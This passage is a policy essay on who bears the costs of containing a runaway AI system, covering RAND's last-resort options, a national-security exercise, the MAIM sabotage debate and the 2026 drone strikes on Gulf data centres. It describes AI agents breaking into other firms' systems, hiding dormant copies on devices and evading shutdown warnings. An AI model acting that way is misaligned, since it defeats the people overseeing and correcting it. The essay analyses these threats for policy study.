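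Health workers linked nine deaths to the shutdown. In Laghman a hospital's ambulance had broken down and nobody could call for another, so a pregnant woman with severe bleeding waited for hours and her baby died. In Zabul three children died because staff could not reach relatives to fetch blood. In Badghis five malnourished children died on the first night of the shutdown in an understaffed hospital where staff could not phone the doctors. An aid organisation reported that two elderly people also died after delays at the border with Pakistan.

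Nobody could work out a national death toll from these individual accounts. Some of the children might have died anyway, given the broken ambulance and the missing staff. But those shortages are also why the telephone mattered so much, since a hospital with a second ambulance and a full night shift can manage for two days without calls.

Afghans fell back on manual methods, which worked best where a delay of a few hours did no harm. Police used radios and sent messengers by motorcycle. A dairy trader visited her suppliers and shops by taxi and broke even. Some business owners travelled to the border and bought Iranian SIM cards. The nurse in Laghman also sent messengers to the provincial hospital, but they could take a full day, too long for a bleeding patient. Aid workers manually registered people returning from Pakistan but then couldn't pay them, because the banks were down and the cash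 had run out.

Uganda's government tried to limit the damage by exempting hospital systems, core banking, immigration and aviation from the shutdown. Up to 40% of daily digital transactions stopped anyway, according to CIPESA's *Assessing the Impact of the 2026 Internet Shutdown on Uganda’s Digital Economy* (2026). The exemptions protected large institutions better than market vendors and motorcycle-taxi drivers, who were among the hardest hit because they live on quick turnover and often take payment by mobile phone.

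Poorer countries would therefore suffer less from some containment measures, but not from all of them. If a developer withdrew a frontier model, a clinic in Badghis, Afghanistan, would probably lose nothing, because it is unlikely to use one. If the authorities closed a cloud region or a network that carried the country's payments and phone calls, the clinic could lose more than a richer hospital would, because it has less to fall back on. Each service the clinic moves onto foreign AI would also increase its losses if the model were withdrawn.

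### Who could afford to recover

Delta could absorb a $500 million loss and hire a prominent lawyer to seek compensation from CrowdStrike and Microsoft. Even in rich countries, most of the loss was uninsured. Hatzor expected insurance to cover between $1.5 billion and $3 billion of the $15 billion. Insurers had little trouble. According to Fortune, the modelling firm CyberCube said the event did not come close to the disasters for which insurers hold capital.

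Smaller businesses are less able to absorb losses. An Afghan internet retailer put his loss over the two days at about $1,500, and other retailers said customers were now reluctant to renew their subscriptions. One Afghan hotel that had been mostly full, largely with foreign visitors and aid staff, still had no guests a week later. In Iran, ASL19 expects some small firms to close for good even though the internet is back. The daily estimates leave out losses that begin or continue after service returns.

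Chris Baryomunsi, the Ugandan minister responsible, said "We are not compensating anybody who made losses" and argued that security mattered more (CGTN, 2026). John Walugembe, who heads a federation of small businesses there, thought an early warning might have prevented some of the losses. Officials containing an AI system would not always be able to give such a warning, because the system might also read it and move elsewhere.

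## RAND's three last-resort options

The shutdowns described so far were each limited to one company's models, one cloud region or one country's network. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, considers three measures the United States could take if a runaway AI system had already spread around the world: shutting down the global internet, exploding nuclear weapons in space to disable electronics on the ground, and releasing software to hunt the system down. Vermeer doubts that any of them would work reliably, and all three would affect countries that had no say in the decision.

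No government has tried any of these measures against an AI system. Only reasoning supports the hunting software, while the evidence for the other two comes from the structure of the internet and from nuclear tests that ended in 1962.

### The emergency Vermeer assumes

Vermeer assumes that the system already runs on computers around the world, or soon will, and that it poses an imminent and catastrophic risk to human well-being and to the continuity of the US government. When he discusses nuclear weapons, he writes more loosely of a threat to the US government *or* humanity, which would cover a system that endangered the US government but not other countries.

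He considers an extinction-level catastrophe unlikely but thinks some loss of control is likely enough to prepare for, according to Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (January 2026). *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months. It also quotes a sceptic, the computer scientist Vishal Misra, who said that the agents in the summer's incidents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and that their test environments had extremely lax security.

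The break-in at Hugging Face fell far short of Vermeer's scenario, because OpenAI could still halt the tests behind it. Shutting down a system is technically fairly simple while it remains inside data centres, according to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025). Vermeer's options are for an emergency in which the chance to do so has passed.

He required each option to be capable of worldwide reach and to be something the United States could, at least conceivably, carry out quickly without other countries' help. He therefore left out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, and missile strikes, which would be hard to carry out globally. The second requirement reflects the need for speed, but it also means he was looking specifically for measures that bypass other governments.

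### Why the internet has no single switch

The internet consists of roughly 200,000 separately run networks that carry one another's traffic. Neighbouring networks exchange information about which addresses they can reach, and if one route fails, traffic can usually take another. No single organisation controls the internet, so nobody can switch it off from one place. Vermeer considers three ways to come close to shutting it down: stopping the largest carriers, disabling the internet's directory, and disconnecting the cables and buildings where networks meet.

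A small group of very large companies carries traffic between most of the internet's other networks. If they all stopped, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But there is no published list of these companies, and Vermeer thinks most of them are outside the United States. If the US government compelled only the American ones to stop, it might cut the country off from the rest of the world. That would seriously harm other countries too. For example, a foreign ministry that keeps its records in Virginia would lose access to them, while a copy of the runaway system in Singapore could keep running.

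The directory is an easier target for the American government. It translates names, such as a bank's web address, into the numbers that computers use to find each other. Twelve organisations run the root servers at the top of this system. Nine are based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. If all twelve stopped, it would still take about a day for most lookups to fail, because many other servers keep copies of the information.

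The bigger problem is that a capable AI system could ignore the directory and use the numbers directly. Vermeer calls the directory a solution to a human problem. Disabling it would stop people from finding their bank's website but might barely slow the AI system.

Physical disconnection would be harder for an AI system to get around, but also much harder to carry out. Undersea cables carry more than 99% of internet traffic between continents, and companies have built or planned over 600. Networks also meet at more than a thousand exchange points, and a few of these handle an outsized share of the traffic, including sites in São Paulo, Frankfurt, Amsterdam, London and northern Virginia. Brazil, Germany, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States could therefore slow the internet more than most other countries could.

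Shutting down the public internet exchanges would not stop all traffic, because many large companies have private links that bypass them and satellites would carry some of it. Vermeer concludes that disconnecting the internet completely in time to be useful is physically impossible. Even a partial disconnection would need thousands of people at hundreds of sites and almost unanimous international agreement. Without that agreement, the United States would have to sabotage buildings in allied countries.

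### Who would lose in an internet shutdown

Vermeer warns of harm to financial systems, industrial controls, public safety, traffic control and military functions, but does not estimate the losses by country. Any total would be unreliable, because estimates for Iran's shutdowns differ widely. It is easier to predict which countries would be most exposed.

Whether payments continued would depend heavily on where they are processed. A state with its own payment system and data centres could keep its banks running, as Iran did during the war, though it would also need its own working directory. A state that relies on a foreign cloud for both could lose card payments, bank transfers and ownership records on the same day.

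Trade would suffer even in well-prepared countries, because exporters need their trading partners to be online too. A port in Kenya might keep its cranes running but be unable to receive a cargo list from Shenzhen or a payment from London. Families would lose contact with relatives abroad, and embassies and aid agencies would also be cut off.

Cutting the cables would probably hurt islands most. A small island may have only one or two cables and some satellite capacity, whereas Germany has many overland connections. Suspected sabotage has already disrupted internet service on islands near Taiwan and in the Arctic, according to Vox. A runaway system would be more likely to seek out places with plenty of computers and many routes between them, so the first places to lose service could be among those where it was least likely to be running.

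A shutdown would also have to last until someone had removed the system by other means. The people searching for copies would have to coordinate without the internet. Gruetzemacher describes how a system might hide dormant parts of itself on consumer devices and restart when news reports showed that restrictions were easing. The surest remedy he mentions is to leave the restrictions in place indefinitely or replace the equipment, which he thinks governments are unlikely to do.

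Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, does not think a complete shutdown is necessary. Partial disruption could still hamper the system, although the system would probably keep spreading. It would also spare many people, but officials would have to choose which regions to disconnect, and an American official choosing alone would have an obvious reason to start with regions outside the United States.

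### How a nuclear pulse would work

The purpose of a nuclear explosion in space would be to destroy the computers on which the runaway system depends, across a wide area and almost at once. The explosion does little direct harm to people on the ground, but its gamma rays knock electrons out of air molecules in the upper atmosphere. The moving electrons produce a brief, very strong burst of radio energy called an electromagnetic pulse. Wires pick up the pulse, and the resulting surge can restart or destroy electronic equipment. A slower pulse follows and can do catastrophic damage to power networks.

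The best-known precedent is Starfish Prime, a July 1962 test in which the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon 400 km above the Pacific. In Hawaii, well over a thousand kilometres away, street lights went out and telephones stopped working. Hawaii had hardly any computers then, so the test cannot show what would happen to a modern city. The engineering firm Metatech, whose 2010 study is Vermeer's main source on the pulse, points out that today's infrastructure has never been exposed to one.

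Vermeer doubts that the pulse would destroy the right machines. Walls weaken it, and large data centres may be especially well protected. Many devices also have some surge protection. The runaway system might survive in a data centre while the pulse disabled the power lines, water pumps and clinics around it. It might also have backups or shielded robots. People would then have to fight it without much of their own computing, communications and electricity.

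Officials have no practical way to settle this doubt in advance, because the only full test would be a real pulse. Vermeer adds that if they knew where the important computers were, they would do better to cut power to those data centres or their region.

### Why borders cannot contain the pulse

An electromagnetic pulse can reach every point on the ground that has a clear line of sight to the explosion. The edge of the exposed area is the horizon as seen from the burst, and its distance along the ground follows from the radius of the Earth (R) and the height of the burst (h):

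distance to horizon = R × arccos(R ÷ (R + h))

For a burst at 400 km, the horizon is about 2,200 km away along the ground (6,371 × arccos(6,371 ÷ 6,771), where 6,371 km is the Earth's approximate radius and the angle is in radians). The exposed circle covers about 15 million square kilometres, nearly twice the area of the contiguous United States. If the burst were above Frankfurt, the circle would include Lisbon, Algiers, Istanbul and Moscow. Even at 100 km, the horizon would be more than 1,100 km away, far beyond Germany's borders.

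Damage inside the circle would be uneven. The pulse weakens with distance, and its strength also depends on its angle to the Earth's magnetic field. Higher bursts expose more land, but to weaker pulses, so Moscow would be exposed to a burst above Frankfurt but might not lose any equipment. Damage could differ even between neighbouring hospitals, depending on their walls and wiring.

Because the pulse is uneven, this option would require many explosions. Vermeer estimates 50 to 100 to cover the contiguous United States with a strong pulse, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. The weaker outer parts of the pulses would overlap across many countries, including some where nobody had found a trace of the runaway system.

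### How other nuclear states might respond

Vermeer's most serious warning is that such an operation would look exactly like the start of a nuclear war. A government that detected the missiles would know that an electromagnetic pulse could disable its communications before a larger attack. It might have only minutes to decide whether to launch its own weapons. Vermeer thinks even America's partners might respond with nuclear weapons, and he points out that removing one existential threat by causing another would do little good.

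He says the United States would need to talk to other governments and signal its intentions credibly. An American president could tell Moscow and Beijing in advance that the target was a machine, but they might not believe it. They would also have to be sure the message was genuine, while a hostile AI might be sending false ones. Even a leader who accepted the explanation would be watching another state destroy the national power grid.

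### Satellites far from the burst

Starfish Prime also damaged at least six satellites, according to Michael Krepon of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. Four were American, but Ariel 1 was British and Kosmos 5 was Soviet. The explosion damaged two-thirds of Ariel 1's solar power supply, and the satellite's tape recorder failed, according to heise online's *How the USA destroyed its Telstar 1 satellite in a nuclear test*. The American communications satellite Telstar went into orbit on 10 July, the day after the explosion, and worked for only four months.

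Telstar was launched after the bomb went off. It failed because the test had left a long-lasting belt of high-energy electrons in the Earth's magnetic field, according to *Collateral Damage to Satellites from an EMP Attack* (Conrad, Gurtman and colleagues, 2010). Satellites that passed through the belt kept absorbing radiation, which shortened the lives of several of them.

Far more people would notice the loss today. *The Effects of High-Altitude Nuclear Explosions on Non-Military Satellites* (Snyder, Putney and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a large burst at 400 km would immediately endanger up to about 20% of the satellites in low orbit, where most satellites are. The trapped electrons would put another large share at risk for months and possibly years. Operators would have to wait for the radiation in the affected orbits to fall before launching replacements. Adequately protecting commercial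 satellites beforehand would cost too much.

These satellites circle the Earth, so an explosion on the far side of the world can still damage the ones a country depends on. After an explosion over North America, a farmer in Argentina could lose weather forecasts and a ship in the Indian Ocean could lose its internet connection. Much higher satellites, such as those that stay above one point on the equator, would escape significant damage.

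Snyder and colleagues modelled a single explosion and found that one much lower, inside the atmosphere, would do less harm to satellites. Vermeer's option would probably use lower bursts than Starfish Prime to get stronger pulses on the ground, but it would need dozens or hundreds of bursts. Nobody has published an estimate of how that many would affect satellites.

The United States has objected to this kind of harm. After American intelligence suggested that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use in orbit, the Pentagon official John Plumb told Congress that the weapon could threaten the satellites of countries and companies worldwide, according to Aerospace America. His argument would apply equally to an American explosion meant to stop an AI system.

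### Software that hunts the runaway system

The hunting software would spare power grids and satellites if it worked as intended. Vermeer describes two kinds. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up processing power, leaving less for the runaway system. A "hunter/killer AI" would search for and delete copies of the system. Nobody has built either, and Vermeer calls both speculative.

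Either kind of software would have to be good at breaking into computers, to follow the runaway system wherever it had gone, and would have to adapt as fast as that system did. The human side would have one advantage, because it could run its software on whole data centres while the runaway system took computing power wherever it could find it. But software capable enough to win might also be too independent for people to control, and Vermeer is unsure whether anyone could make it both capable enough and controllable.

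The vermin, which are self-copying software, could also remain on other people's computers after the runaway system is gone. Vermeer would ideally give them a kill switch but says it might be optional, partly because the runaway system could find it and use it against them, and partly because recovery might be a secondary concern. The designers might reasonably accept that risk in an emergency, but a hospital in another country would see it differently if its computers were still crowded with vermin afterwards.

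Gruetzemacher would use these tools later in an emergency. He argues that they cannot immediately cut a system off from computers, networks or power, so they are better suited to cleaning up after other measures have contained it. Waiting would also give governments more time to agree on where the software could go.

### Consent and suspicion

The hunting software would have to enter computers abroad because the runaway system would be running on them, and it would also search many computers that turned out not to be running it. OpenAI's models broke into other companies' systems in July 2026, and *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) said that a human who did the same would have committed a felony. An American agency that sent software into German computers without permission would be doing something very similar, whatever its purpose.

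Vermeer does not explain how other countries might give permission. The German government could agree to let the software in, but companies and private individuals own most of the computers, so the government would need their consent or a law that overrode it. Before agreeing, German officials would want to know what the software could read and delete, who could stop it, and who would pay if it erased a clinic's records. Their engineers would need to inspect it. This would be difficult to arrange during a crisis, and every extra person who saw the software would increase the risk that the runaway system would learn to evade it.

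Without consent, the software would be easy to mistake for an attack. Like a spy's program, it would exploit security flaws, keep its access and examine what it found. Governments would also have reason to be suspicious, since *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that rival states will spy on and secretly sabotage each other's AI projects. If China found American software deleting files in one of its AI data centres, it would struggle to check Washington's explanation and could easily disbelieve it.

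The mistake could also hamper the search. Chinese engineers might remove the software, disconnect the data centre or retaliate against American networks while the runaway system kept spreading. Two hostile governments would probably take longer to work out what had happened than Hugging Face and OpenAI did in July.

### Comparing the three measures

| Measure | Who could act alone | Who suffers without having consented | How reversible the harm is |
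|---|---|---|---|
| Global internet shutdown | Nobody could do it completely; the United States could perhaps disable most of the directory or isolate itself | Almost everyone who depends on the internet, especially in states that keep payments and records abroad | Connections can return, but perhaps only after a long search; deaths and failed businesses are permanent |
| Nuclear pulse | The United States, or another state with enough suitable weapons and missiles | People within the horizon of each burst, and satellite users anywhere | Owners must replace damaged equipment; some orbits stay dangerous for months or years; a nuclear war could not be undone |
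| Hunting software | Possibly any state with advanced AI and hacking skills, once someone has built it | Owners of every computer it enters, including clean ones | Owners with backups can restore files; software without a kill switch might go on spreading |

The American government could carry out the nuclear option with the least foreign help, and that option could do the worst and most lasting harm abroad. The hunting software does not exist, but it might do the least harm, and Vermeer thinks it is more likely to be effective than the other two options.

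He suggests using the measures in layers. The hunting software would go first, internet restrictions would then limit the system's ability to spread, and nuclear weapons would remain a last resort. Together, the three could harm other countries more than the sum of their separate effects, because each measure might remove the substitutes for what the previous one had destroyed. For example, an island that had lost its cables would turn to satellites, which a nuclear burst could disable. The measures could also interfere with each other, since disconnecting a region would trap copies of the runaway system there but keep out the software sent to delete them.

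### Criticism of the paper

Critics mostly accept Vermeer's pessimism. Nate Soares, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told Vox that he was glad national security researchers were taking up the subject and that he broadly agreed with the conclusions. He was more sceptical than Vermeer about using AI to control AI. Vox compares the hunting software to the cane toads that Australia introduced in the 1930s to eat beetles. The toads did little to the beetles and killed a lot of other species.

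Vox also questions the assumption behind all three options that people would still control their governments and armed forces. A system that had spread around the world might have interfered with both, and might have read about these measures and prepared for them. These possibilities strengthen Vermeer's case that the measures are unreliable. They also mean that other countries could suffer the full harm of a measure the system had prepared for.

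Sean Lawson (2026) objects to this kind of planning in general, though not to the RAND paper in particular. He argues in *The Day After 2* that American debates about cybersecurity have followed the same pattern for thirty years: experts treat a catastrophe as inevitable, and the press takes their frightening scenario as evidence that the threat is real. This criticism applies less to Vermeer than to most, because he tested whether popular drastic remedies would work and found that they probably would not. But he assumes a globally distributed AI system without estimating how likely one is, so a government could not use his paper alone to decide how much harm to other countries the danger would justify.

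Vermeer takes the damage to humanity seriously, but he does not break it down by country. For anyone outside the United States, this is the paper's largest gap, and it comes from the paper's rule that the United States must be able to act alone. Other states appear mainly as owners of infrastructure that the United States does not control, or as governments that might retaliate. In his conclusions, Vermeer recognises the limits of acting alone and recommends planning with other countries before a crisis. Each government could then act quickly on its own territory, which would do less damage and leave the decision with someone who answers to the people affected.

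One measure he leaves for future research is building controls into AI chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed in 2024 that advanced chips run only with a valid licence, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Withholding licences could stop the chips without blacking out a city. The think tank says countries with access to such chips would have to coordinate to make sure all the chips had the controls, and foreign buyers already worry about who could switch the chips off.

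Gruetzemacher puts more emphasis on preparing for the side-effects, first by securing food supplies, then medicines and electricity. He argues that officials will be readier to order a necessary shutdown if they know people can get through it. That is a good reason for every country to prepare. But if only some can afford to, a United States with full emergency stores could order a drastic measure with more confidence, while the losses in a country without them would be as large as before.

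## Acting against a system in another state's territory

In 2025 RAND asked groups of American officials and analysts what the president should do about a deadly cyberattack. They wanted to confront China if it had launched the attack, but to seek its help if a runaway AI system was responsible. Any government that finds a dangerous system running abroad similarly has to know what it is dealing with before it can choose between attacking and asking the other state for help.

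No state has yet attacked a runaway AI system on foreign soil. The closest evidence comes from that exercise, a disputed theory about sabotaging rival AI projects, and Iran's drone strikes on Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026. The strikes show how an attack on a data centre affects its customers, although they were acts of war unrelated to containment.

### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise

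*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions that RAND ran over two months from spring 2025. Each had 11 to 14 players, for a total of 50 across the four. Seventeen were current or former American officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other organisations. The third group had one official and 11 analysts, while the fourth had only officials.

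The players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior group that advises the president in a crisis. In the first turn, a cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there were reports of similar attacks worldwide. Nobody knew who was responsible. The players had to decide whom to suspect, how to respond and how to prevent another attack.

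The second turn took place a week later. The players learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through networks worldwide and taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals. The facilitator asked the players to reconsider their earlier advice and recommend new measures.

All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines and cut critical infrastructure off from attack, but they doubted the government could do this selectively. Once they knew about the agents, they all wanted to strike back. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care, and they wanted to have a back channel to China in place before any crisis, for discussing a runaway AI.

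The players' advice depended mainly on attribution, or working out who or what is behind an attack. The last column of this table is an inference, not a RAND finding.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | Who else might suffer |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Taiwan and its neighbours |
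| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it | Countries where the terrorists operate |
| A runaway AI system | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks | Anyone who relies on those networks |

The players thought these responses were incompatible. The United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while working closely with it to secure the world's networks. If Washington blamed China by mistake, it would antagonise the government whose help it most needed, and the agents would keep spreading. If China was responsible and Washington failed to recognise it, American officials would be sharing their defensive plans with the attacker.

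The exercise supplied the answer after a week, but real investigators might not have one by then. In July 2026 Hugging Face spent several days fighting an intruder without knowing that it came from OpenAI. That case was fairly easy because OpenAI could check its own records and came forward. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, expect advanced AI to be able to imitate another country's coding style and methods, so investigators might mistake a runaway system for a foreign intelligence service, or the reverse.

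Because of this uncertainty, the players looked for "no-regret" steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered, and planning how to disable dangerous robots. Isolating a data centre could still harm its users, however. A foreign bank with records inside would lose access to them even if the attacker had never entered.

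### What the exercise can show

An exercise like this is a good way to learn which questions experienced people ask first and which plans they discover they lack. All four groups, with different members, asked for a back channel to China, which is decent evidence that American officials would want one. RAND can also rerun the scenario with one thing changed, and is considering a version in which the players can identify the attacker quickly.

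The exercise cannot show how likely such an attack is, because RAND wrote the attack into the scenario. It also cannot show that the players' measures would work or that a real president would accept their advice. The players had two hours and no personal stake in the outcome.

It also cannot show whether other countries would cooperate, since every player represented the US government. No one represented China or a country whose data centres the players might want to isolate. The players asked about the social and economic side-effects of their emergency measures, but Smith and colleagues describe the missing analysis in terms of effects on American society. A player representing a foreign health ministry would probably have asked about effects in other countries too.

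### Sabotage as a deterrent

The exercise begins after people have lost control. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (March 2025), deals mainly with an earlier stage. It considers what a government would do if it thought a rival was about to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a government would feel threatened by a rival's AI project whether or not the rival kept control of the AI. A rival that kept control could develop weapons that nobody else could resist, and an AI that escaped control would itself endanger every country. They therefore expect other powers to threaten to sabotage the project before it is finished, a situation they call "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

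The sabotage could escalate in stages:

- spying on the developer's staff, messages and buildings
- covert sabotage, such as stealing the model, spoiling its training or making chips fail more often
- open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them
- physical attacks on the same targets
- wider hostilities, including attacks on many data centres and threats to targets unrelated to AI.

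Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect governments to show restraint because large AI projects are hard to protect. No current defence can stop a hypersonic missile from hitting a data centre above ground. An underground one could take three to five times as long to build and push the cost of the project into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Spies and hackers could still get in. A government that expects to lose its project before completion has little reason to race ahead. They argue that this will probably lead to a stalemate that delays superintelligence and prevents many losses of control.

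They think governments would have to maintain the stalemate deliberately. Each side should know what the other would do at every stage, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war. Better cyberattacks would make missiles less necessary. Inspections could help distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs consumer services. They also think countries should build large AI data centres far from cities.

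Building data centres in remote areas would protect people living nearby from an attack, but it would not protect the customers who rely on them. If an attack destroyed a data centre in a desert, a hospital 2,000 km away would still lose the records stored there. An attack on a power plant could also cut off electricity to homes and clinics that have no connection with AI.

MAIM is only a partial guide to containment, because it relies on a government that can weigh a threat and back down. Threats would not deter a system that had already escaped, and the government of the country where it was running might not know it was there. A runaway system could also hide in an ordinary commercial data centre, unlike the huge training projects MAIM is about. The theory is more useful for predicting what tools governments might have ready. A state that had prepared to sabotage its rivals' data centres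 could use much the same tools against a runaway system in a data centre abroad.

### Disputes over whether the threat would work

A deterrent threat needs a trigger that the other side can recognise. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas a country can approach superintelligence in steps that are each too small to justify a war. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose setting the trigger at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human involvement.

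In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replies that this is the last possible moment to react. He also finds the plan circular. A government would need inspections to know whether its rival had crossed the line, but it is supposed to obtain them by threatening to attack if the rival crosses it. He would put the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can observe more easily.

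Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that most projections have a recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also deny that a trigger has to be precise. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested that threshold. But Wildeford and Delaney use the same American position against MAIM, since it could also deter China from sabotaging an American AI project. Both points may be right, in which case the vague threat of nuclear retaliation could cancel out the vague threat of sabotage.

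The critics also doubt that governments would know what their rivals were doing. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines American officials who notice China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it is close to superintelligence and order sabotage, when the chips are actually for a national cloud service. He also notes that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because software improvements had reduced the hardware it needed. Future developers might spread their work over many sites or put it underground.

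Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the largest projects still need data centres too big and too hot to hide easily, and that security at most AI companies is lax enough for a capable state to spy on them. This answer is reasonable for projects that train the most advanced models, but much weaker for a runaway copy, which needs less equipment and might be trying to hide. Arnold's false alarm should worry bystanders most, because the sabotaged cloud service would have had ordinary customers, some of them abroad.

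Poor information could also lead to early attacks. Arnold describes each side deciding to strike first because it fears that the other will strike as soon as it sees a breakthrough coming. Even a mistaken fear could have this effect. Karl Mueller, whose argument appears in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, even if they are wrong about what it can do.

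Hendrycks and Khoja accept the danger but blame the race to build superintelligence, which would frighten governments even if nobody had thought of MAIM. They think agreed stages, regular talks and inspections would make an early attack less likely. They may be right that MAIM improves on an unregulated race, but it would still leave other countries' hospitals and banks exposed whenever the talks failed.

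Abecassis also objects that sabotage may only delay an AI project. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. This matters for bystanders because, if sabotage is not enough, a government may turn to punishment and attack things that have nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop a project, because the rival must spend money on protection and reveals its intentions by doing so.

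Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* estimates how likely the whole argument is to hold, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. It gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, it gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and if they did, a 60% chance that Washington would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three conditions hold.

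These are one researcher's guesses, but they imply a 42% chance (0.7 × 0.6) of serious attacks, whether or not Washington backs down. For a country whose services run in the same data centres, that number is more relevant than the headline figure.

Some RAND researchers would rather make attacks pointless than threaten them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) calls for an AI industry resilient enough to keep operating after an attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint. Customers abroad would benefit if their services also survived. But a computing network that can survive an attack could also be harder to shut down if the AI running on it became dangerous.

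### The drone strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres

After Iran's strikes on 1 March 2026, AWS confirmed that drones had "directly struck" two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that another had landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* cites the Uptime Institute, which called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud providers.

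The military effect of the strikes is less clear. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) cites an Iranian news agency as saying that Iran deliberately targeted the Bahrain site to investigate its role in supporting enemy forces. The American military runs some of its work on AWS, including Anthropic's Claude for certain intelligence tasks. A week after the strikes, nobody had publicly established whether they had interrupted any of this work.

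The effects on civilians were clear by the next morning. AWS divides its UAE region into three zones, each a separate group of data centres, so that customers' services can keep running if one zone fails. The strikes took two offline. Rented servers, storage and databases failed, and so did the services built on them. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank reported problems with its platforms and mobile app, according to Outlook Business' *AWS UAE Data Center Hit Amid Iran-Israel War, Regional Services Disrupted*. IBTimes UK's *Amazon AWS Data Centres Hit by Iranian Drone Strikes* reported that people in the UAE could not pay for taxis, order food or check their bank balances.

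Kahn describes failures in banking, payments, deliveries and business software across the region but does not break them down by country. Foreigners make up nearly 89% of the UAE's population, so the losses also fell on citizens of countries that Iran did not hit. A worker who could not open a banking app probably could not use it to send wages home, so some of the harm may have reached families in other countries.

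Fintech News reported that the UAE authorities cut power to a group of the data centres because of the fire, and EnterpriseAM adds that this included the backup generators. This decision was much easier than it would be with a runaway AI system, because officials knew which building was on fire and nobody disputed that there was an emergency.

AWS told customers to back up their data and move their work to other regions. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that AWS at first expected repairs to take at least a day, but announced in September that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that the damage in Bahrain extended across several zones and exceeded what the backup design could withstand. Some of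 the Gulf customers had no services left to restore, whereas customers affected by the CrowdStrike failure and the Virginia outage had mainly needed theirs switched back on.

The strikes would have been a poor way to contain an AI system. One UAE zone stayed in service, so a system with a copy there would have survived while banks lost records held in the damaged zones. The system could also have moved abroad, as AWS advised its customers to do. A more careful attacker might do less damage. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Kahn quotes, notes that destroying some of the cooling equipment can take a data centre fully offline. That might leave customers' files intact, but it would stop every service in the building.

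The Gulf states were also promoting themselves as a place to build AI. Their plans included Stargate UAE, which would be the largest AI site outside the United States. By September the UAE was considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. A former American official had earlier suggested missile defences. Both are sensible precautions for a country just hit by drones, but *Superintelligence Strategy* warns against protecting large AI data centres in this way, because rivals may take it as preparation for a bid for dominance. A Gulf state that fortifies its data centres to protect its banks' records could therefore make them look more suspicious to Beijing or Washington.

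### A runaway system in a shared data centre

Suppose a runaway system based on an American company's model is running in a data centre in a small third country. The building also holds the records of the country's main hospitals and largest bank. The system is costing American firms $50 million a day but has not harmed anyone locally. American investigators are fairly sure they have found the right building. Local engineers need three days to move the hospital and bank records to another site.

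Waiting for the move would cost the United States $150 million. Closing the building at once would cost the host country, say, $10 million a day in lost services, or $30 million before everything was running again. On these figures, the United States could pay the host's full losses and still be $120 million better off, which gives the two governments room for a deal. The calculation leaves out any deaths and assumes that the harm does not grow or spread during the wait.

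The host government's ministers would be closing their own hospitals on the word of foreign investigators, to protect firms in another country. They would want time for their own engineers to confirm that the system was there, and a written promise of payment. But refusing to act would be risky too, since the system might attack local targets next, or the Americans might lose patience.

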